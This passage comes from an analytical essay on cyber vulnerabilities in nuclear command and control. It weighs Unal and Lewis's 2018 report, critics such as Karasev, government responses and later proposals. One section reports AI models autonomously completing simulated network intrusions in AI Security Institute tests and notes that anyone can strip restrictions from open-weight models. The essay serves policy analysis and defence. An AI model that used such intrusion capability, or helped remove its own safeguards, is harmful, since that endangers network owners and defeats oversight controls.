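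Karasev adds that, according to the media, the GAO's review covered two future parts of the American nuclear force, the Columbia-class submarine and the missile intended to replace Minuteman. If so, the review is more relevant to nuclear weapons than the audits of missile defence. But inclusion in the review does not mean that testers had broken into either system. Both programmes were at an early stage, so the finding was at best a warning about problems that engineers still had time to fix.

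In 2008, a GAO study of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists design nuclear warheads, found weaknesses in how the laboratory identified users, encrypted sensitive information and monitored compliance with its own security rules. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency later set up a programme to manage such risks across its sites. Unal and Lewis mention the GAO study only briefly, though it is better evidence for their argument than the Patriot story.

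Afina and colleagues find it encouraging that the United States looks for these failures and publishes some of them. They ask what similar audits would reveal in other nuclear states. A country that publishes nothing may look safer than the United States only because outsiders have no audits to read.

### The ministry's reply and the secrecy objection

Britain's Ministry of Defence responded on the day the 2018 report appeared, saying it had "absolute confidence in our robust measures" to protect the nuclear deterrent, according to Verdict, a business and technology website. The ministry said that it regularly assessed the deterrent's protection against cyberattacks and that Britain was doubling its investment in cybersecurity to £1.9 billion. That sum was for cybersecurity "across the board", so it shows little about spending on nuclear weapons in particular. The statement did not address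 any of the weaknesses that Unal and Lewis had described.

Readers of The Times raised more specific objections, and Verdict reprinted two of them. One reader called the report "vague scaremongering", arguing that nuclear command systems sit in submarines and underground bunkers with their own secure links. Isolation makes an attack harder, but attackers could still get in through repairs, suppliers and staff, because all of these bring something or someone inside. Blair also reported internet connections at the Minuteman silos, which suggests that systems can be less isolated than people suppose.

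Another reader argued that anyone who knew the specifications of Britain's command system could not publish them, so the report was probably "pure conjecture". This objection is harder to dismiss because Unal and Lewis worked from open sources. They could say that systems of this kind often have the weaknesses they described, but they could not test whether a particular British system did.

However, secrecy makes it just as hard for anyone outside government to check whether the ministry's confidence is justified. In a July 2026 written answer on the UK Parliament website, the ministry told an MP that it could not give details of how it secures the deterrent, on national security grounds. Governments have good reasons to withhold technical details, but the American audits show that a government can publish general findings without telling attackers how to get in.

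### How difficult an attack would be

Unal's later work is more cautious than the 2018 report. The report called the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high" and listed criminals, terrorists and lone hackers among the possible attackers, though it considered other states the biggest threat. Two months later, in *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal wrote that an attack on a nuclear weapons system would need "extraordinary state-level capabilities". The attacker would have to exploit a range of weaknesses to get into closed networks, physically or remotely. Both claims can be true, since many people may attempt an attack that very few could carry out. But she also wrote that states had "not yet undertaken such an attack", which is difficult to reconcile with the report's use of the North Korean missile failures.

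By 2020 she and her co-authors were warning against exaggerating the danger. Afina and colleagues write that plugging an infected USB stick into a system does not necessarily compromise it, because other barriers may stop the infection. They also suggest that officials may underestimate the danger while civil society overstates it, and that "false confidence and false stress are equally problematic". False stress, by which they mean excessive fear, could distort decisions and lead to overspending, while false confidence could contribute to an accidental nuclear launch.

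These do not seem equally bad, because wasted money is a much smaller harm than a nuclear launch. The comparison makes more sense if fear also affects decisions in a crisis, for example by making leaders mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Even then, a government that prepares too much in peacetime can correct its mistake later.

The barriers matter less if many more people can now get past them. According to the 2020 paper, sophisticated offensive capabilities were "in the hands of a small number of actors". Karasev disagrees and says that "in some estimates" more than 60 countries have cyber weapons. He does not name the estimates, and he acknowledges that it is very difficult to judge how sophisticated any country's capabilities are. His figure does not settle the disagreement, because it also depends on what counts as a cyber weapon, and a state that can disrupt a ministry's website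 may be far from able to enter another state's NC3.

AI models have since become able to carry out simulated attacks on computer networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder tests, and by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own.

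Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the attacker, because no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

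Safeguards may not keep this ability scarce for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its restrictions. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the gap between these models and the leading ones in cyber tests had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent advances.

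Zero Energy was a simulated company network, not an NC3 system. The models found and exploited weaknesses in this well-protected network, which takes part of the skill that Unal thought only states had. They did not have to cross an air gap, recruit an insider or understand secret military equipment, and no result of this kind shows that they could launch or disable a nuclear weapon. The result matters most for the contractors, whose offices run on ordinary company networks. If the seven missile-defence firms still had the weak passwords and unrepaired faults that the auditors found in 2017, an attacker might now need far less expertise to steal their technical information. Breaking into a working command system from there would still be a separate and much harder task.

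## What the authors proposed, and the objections

Unal and Lewis accept that no system has ever been impenetrable, so most of their proposals aim at resilience, the ability of a system to keep working, or recover, after an attack gets through. They set out the proposals in about two pages, without estimating costs or setting priorities. Several would reduce one danger while increasing another.

### Time, people and back-up channels

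A false warning is most dangerous when leaders have only minutes to act on it. Unal and Lewis suggest building more time into the decision, making more people responsible for it and sharing more intelligence, so that leaders could check a warning against other sources.

Waiting would give officials a chance to find the error. But a government that expects to lose its land-based missiles in a first strike can risk waiting only if enough of its other weapons, and the means to order their use, would survive. Britain, whose missiles are at sea, could wait more easily than a country that relied on silos. Unal and Lewis ask for country-by-country studies of survivability but do not connect them to the proposal for more time.

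A second or third decision-maker might question a doubtful warning, but not if they were all looking at the same corrupted data. Each would also give an attacker another person to impersonate or cut off, and gathering them would take time. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, which Unal later wrote with Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), lists questions with no definitive answer, including whether it is better to have more decision-makers, as a check, or fewer, for speed and clarity.

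Russia may already have such a check. Unal and colleagues cite a 2001 analysis according to which the president and the defence minister would both have to order a first strike, so that military leaders could stop a president from acting alone. But Russian law gives the president the final say, and Unal and colleagues could not establish whether the arrangement still applies.

Unal and Lewis recommend back-up channels, both digital and analogue, to protect orders against jamming. An intruder in a digital network might be unable to interfere with a message sent by separate analogue equipment. But every extra channel needs hardware, staff and maintenance, which give attackers more points of access. Crews also need a rule for what to do when the channels carry conflicting orders.

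Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of blocking each of two independent channels, and the same chance of inserting a false order into each. If crews obey an order that arrives on either channel, the chance of losing a real order is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, but the chance of receiving a false one is about 1 in 50. If crews obey only when both channels agree, the chance of losing a real order rises to about 1 in 50, and the chance of obeying a false one falls to 1 in 10,000. With only two channels, a back-up can therefore guard well against blocked orders or false ones, but not both. The American navy reportedly requires submarines to confirm an unexpected order with a second source, which favours protection against false orders.

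Sharing intelligence with allies has a similar drawback, because links between allied command centres are among the 13 vulnerable areas that Unal and Lewis list.

Unal returned to back-ups in November 2020, when she called for alternatives to GPS, including local ones on the ground, in evidence to British MPs (House of Commons Defence Committee, *The Integrated Review*, 2020). The other witness, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recalled that the United States had largely dismantled LORAN, an older ground-based radio system, once GPS was available. Unal's advice matters more for conventional forces than for Britain's nuclear deterrent, since Afina and colleagues report that Trident missiles are believed to navigate without GPS.

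### Design, purchasing and tests

Unal and Lewis recommend considering cybersecurity from the design stage onwards and reviewing major purchases, to guard against equipment that arrives with weaknesses or hidden software. They also want stress tests and simulations to check whether components supply reliable information.

Afina and colleagues give an example of what happens otherwise. The US Army fitted its Dragoon infantry vehicle with more powerful weapons before anyone had found and fixed its cyber vulnerabilities, most of which predated the upgrade. They also report that in 2018 a team testing the software that American commanders use to plan deployments did not follow the approved test plan and tried no advanced attacks. The Pentagon kept using the software without knowing how well it would withstand such an attack.

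Much of American NC3 also consists of decades-old equipment that was built too long ago for security to be included at the design stage. Engineers can patch and test it, but each visit is another opportunity for the kind of attack during maintenance that worries Unal and Lewis.

Stricter purchasing rules may drive suppliers away. Unal told the House of Commons Defence Committee that, as far as she knew, the Ministry of Defence concentrated on its largest contractors and left them to deal with the smaller firms below them, which she considered the biggest risk. James Lewis agreed about the weakness. He said some American suppliers had responded to new security requirements by leaving the defence market, because commercial products were less trouble, but he thought the problem was manageable.

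Unal and Lewis point out that governments want software companies to repair flaws, but their own cyber agencies may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it against a rival. Others can then find or steal it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Unal and Lewis do not say how a government should choose between repairing a flaw and keeping it secret.

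### Exercises, hotlines and public scrutiny

Leaders may have had little practice at judging a warning they cannot trust. Unal and Lewis want them to take part in exercises that simulate great uncertainty and severe time pressure, and insist that they attend in person instead of sending deputies or staff. This seems one of the cheapest and most useful of the proposals, since a deputy's experience does little to help a president who has to decide alone. But a realistic exercise can alarm an opponent. Historians still disagree about how close NATO's 1983 nuclear exercise, Able Archer, came to causing a real crisis.

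Unal and Lewis suggest that a dedicated cybersecurity team may have to join each submarine patrol. A submerged crew cannot easily ask experts on shore for help, because transmitting could reveal the submarine's position. But the team would need deep access to the submarine's systems, which would add to the insider risk. Unal and Lewis also propose national emergency teams for the control systems in nuclear weapons factories and laboratories.

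Cyber incident hotlines would let governments talk directly when tension was high and reconsider what was happening before they responded. A hotline works only if the person who answers believes the caller. A government might also hesitate to tell a rival that its own warning system had been hacked, since the call would reveal when it was weakest.

Unal and Lewis do not expect nuclear-armed governments to discuss weaknesses in their systems openly, in public or with each other, except perhaps Britain and the United States, whose systems are closely connected. They therefore ask academics, think tanks and campaign groups to press for information, and governments to hold open discussions with journalists and members of parliament. They ask the same of countries without nuclear weapons, especially those that host an ally's weapons.

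### Which dangers to address first

Unal and Lewis recommend that governments deciding where to begin describe each risk by its threat, vulnerability and consequence, rather than estimate its probability. For a submarine in port, the threat might be a foreign state able to tamper with repair equipment, the vulnerability might be the moment when contractors connect that equipment, and the consequence might be a missile that fails or goes off course. They call this a new approach, although American homeland security officials had combined the same three elements since the 2000s.

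The method helps officials notice dangers but not compare them. Some attacks are more likely or more harmful than others, even if any of them could compromise a whole system. Unal and Lewis leave rating the threat from each attack to a future study.

They also miscount the cases that planners would have to consider. Because nine countries have nuclear weapons, they write, there are "at a minimum, 18 scenarios" with an aggressor and a defender. They do not show the calculation, but counting each country once in each role gives 18. Each of the nine could attack any of the other eight, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 combinations, so "at a minimum, 18" is far too low, though not strictly false.

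Even the figure of 72 covers only attacks by one nuclear state on another. It leaves out terrorists and criminals, whom Unal and Lewis also worry about, and cases in which a third country fakes an attack so that the victim blames someone else. If all three countries have nuclear weapons, there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 such combinations. Many are far-fetched, such as those involving a French attack on Britain, so the larger numbers make it more necessary to rank the possibilities.

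Unal's later papers address parts of this problem. In 2019 Unal argued that NATO should prioritize being ready to spot threats and defend critical assets, whatever the likelihood of an attack. This approach doesn't require NATO to know an opponent's intentions. But no alliance can be equally ready for everything, so planners who refuse to estimate likelihood will probably still rely on unstated guesses about it.

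She also found a problem with common standards, which the 2018 report had recommended. If all the allies use the same protections, they all share any remaining weakness. Unal suggested voluntary good practice as an alternative for allies who thought this too risky.

The 2020 paper organises NATO's defences under five themes, which together amount to information assurance, meaning measures that keep information accurate, authentic, available and confidential and give users grounds to trust it:

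- software and networks
- data, both its secrecy and its accuracy
- hardware, such as sensors and cables
- control over who can enter sites and systems
- awareness among staff, and security from the design stage

Afina and colleagues drew the themes from NATO documents and caution that the themes are not official policy. They also point out that one breach can involve several themes. In 2011, for example, malicious software reportedly recorded every keystroke of the pilots who flew American Predator and Reaper drones, so a failure to protect software also exposed data.

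Afina and colleagues do not say in their themes what to protect first, but they come closer in the paper's conclusion. NATO cannot defend everything, they write, so it should decide which assets are too important to put at any risk and accept more risk for the others. They think some technical weaknesses may even be useful in the long run, because organisations learn from small incidents, whereas leaders deciding on a launch have almost no margin for error. Setting priorities this way is a clear improvement on treating all attack vectors alike. However, they count NC3 among the things NATO must protect most without ranking its parts, which range from warning satellites to submarine radio.

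### Human judgement

By 2022 Unal had shifted focus from equipment to the people who interpret it. Unal and colleagues describe nuclear policy as a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem that the people involved cannot agree on how to define and cannot safely solve by trial and error. They argue that people in a crisis take mental shortcuts and rely on intuition, so policies that assume rational leaders may fail.

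Their recommendations cover both presidents and the duty officers who first see a warning. Officers should learn about common biases, such as noticing only evidence that confirms what they already believe. They should also be able to report through more than one chain of command, so that a single superior cannot discard important information. Unal and colleagues compare this preparation to surgeons mentally rehearsing a difficult operation.

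The comparison with surgeons is only partly convincing. Surgeons operate often and soon learn whether they were right, but hardly any officer will ever see a real nuclear attack, so training has to rely on invented cases. Reporting through several chains could also slow a warning that has to reach the president in minutes.

The paper's case studies include the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was wrong. Such cases are good evidence that human judgement can stop a machine's mistake. But they come from crises that ended safely, so they cannot show how often an officer in Petrov's position would choose correctly. Petrov also relied partly on the kind of intuition that Unal and colleagues want officers to examine more closely. They recommend balancing intuition and reason, which is sensible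 but hard to turn into a rule.

### Karasev's objections

Karasev praises the research in the 2020 paper but thinks the lack of any proposed joint steps with other nuclear states, including Russia, "essentially nullifies" its recommendations. He objects that the paper treats Russia and China mainly as enemies to study and as risky suppliers of military equipment. He recalls that Washington and Moscow kept talking even at the height of the Cold War.

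This criticism of the 2020 paper is fair, though it applies much less to Unal's work as a whole. The 2018 report, which Karasev mentions, proposed hotlines between governments and suggested that states explore arms control and other cooperative measures to reduce miscalculation. But it gave arms control only part of a sentence and did not say what a treaty might limit or how anyone would check compliance. The 2022 paper went further by recommending risk reduction centres between nuclear states, and between nuclear and non-nuclear states. These centres are permanent offices for exchanging notices and clearing up misunderstandings.

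Karasev also disputes the claim that all NATO members share responsibility for protecting the alliance's nuclear command systems. He would give the main responsibility to the nuclear powers, because NATO's NC3 depends so heavily on America's. Unal and Lewis had said much the same in 2018, when they argued that nuclear states were responsible for reducing cyber risk in NC3. But Afina and colleagues have a good reason to include the other members. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American nuclear bombs, and each member is responsible for the equipment on its own territory, so the United States may have the main duty but cannot secure their networks alone.

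His most interesting objection is that protection could be dangerous. He argues that if one side secured its NC3 and the other did not, the protected side could hack its opponent's command systems and then strike first, with less fear of suffering the same. He concludes that states should not remove weaknesses in their NC3 unilaterally.

The wargame by Schneider and colleagues offers slight support, because teams with a hack used nuclear weapons more often if they had no weakness of their own. But the difference was only about three teams, and no team without a hack used nuclear weapons, which suggests that the ability to attack mattered more than good defences.

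Karasev's conclusion also does not follow for warning systems. A country that leaves its satellites and radars open to false data is more likely to launch by mistake, and its rival would be the probable target. Russia and the United States are therefore each safer if the other's warnings are accurate. His argument is a better reason to limit attacks on command systems than to delay defending them.

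Opinions also differ on who is to blame for the lack of cooperation. Karasev points to American restrictions, in force since 2017, on cybersecurity agreements with Russia. James Lewis told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he had helped negotiate the 2015 United Nations norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. He said the same deal would be impossible in 2020 because Russia and China had lost interest in cooperating.

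### What governments have done

Governments have acted on several of these subjects since 2018, but there is no good evidence that they did so because of Unal and Lewis. Afina and colleagues note that the American Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 listed data integrity as part of a resilient NC3 network. The review appeared only weeks after the Chatham House report, so the report is unlikely to have influenced it.

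The closest match to Unal and Lewis's call for rigorous testing came in December 2021, when Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems. Supporters call it the fail-safe review. NTI, which had campaigned for it, has a much stronger claim to have influenced it than Chatham House does. On purchasing, the Pentagon began writing graded cybersecurity requirements into new contracts in November 2025.

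Governments have done less to change who decides. American and British leaders can still order a launch alone. A British prime minister can name deputies to decide if the prime minister is killed, but they have no power to question an order. This arrangement was introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before the report. New warning satellites may give the United States some more time, since Afina and colleagues say they should detect launches earlier and be harder to destroy.

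Something like the hotlines Unal and Lewis proposed already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up risk reduction centres in their capitals, and Unal and colleagues say that these centres notify each other of cyber incidents as well as missile launches. In 2013 the American and Russian presidents issued a joint statement on building confidence in cyberspace, though Karasev says that the cooperation it promised has since ended. Norway and Russia have no such centre, even though Russia's warning system identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile attack in 1995. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

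NATO has done most on space. It declared space an operational domain in November 2019. Unal had discussed the idea four months earlier, but she noted then that observers already expected the decision. NATO has since opened a space centre at Ramstein in Germany.

### Two later proposals

Julia Cournoyer, who worked with Unal on the 2022 paper, sorts defences for satellites into three groups in *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks* (2025). Mitigation means immediate protection, such as encryption and detecting intruders. Adaptation covers longer-term changes, such as training and making allies' systems work together, and resilience covers back-ups and alternative ways to navigate.

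Her main example is better evidence than most of the cases in the 2018 report. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disrupted internet service for tens of thousands of people in Ukraine and the rest of Europe by attacking their modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network, without having to touch the satellite. The attack did not involve nuclear forces, but it supports the view that protecting a satellite is of little use if the equipment on the ground is weak.

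Cournoyer's categories are clearer than the loose list in the 2018 paper because they separate urgent repairs from slower reforms. She also wants NATO members to develop common standards, which raises Unal's worry about shared weaknesses again. She acknowledges that the plan depends on NATO staying united, while President Trump has questioned whether he would defend allies who do not spend enough on defense.

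Emily Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, comes closer to answering Karasev because her proposal is open to every state. In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, Crawford (2026) points out that no existing treaty mentions NC3. She thinks a new treaty is unlikely and proposes 15 rules for a non-binding code, modelled on the Hague Code of Conduct, under which states announce their missile launches in advance.

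Governments can agree on a non-binding code more easily than a binding one, but they can also ignore it more easily. James Lewis defended such agreements before the House of Commons Defence Committee, saying they can work if governments are politically committed to them, but he added that Russia and China had broken the 2015 norms without consequences. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, have not joined the Hague Code. Crawford's code would also be harder to verify than the Hague Code, because other countries can see a missile launch and compare it with the announcement, but they cannot see whether a government has tested its command software or trained its duty officers.
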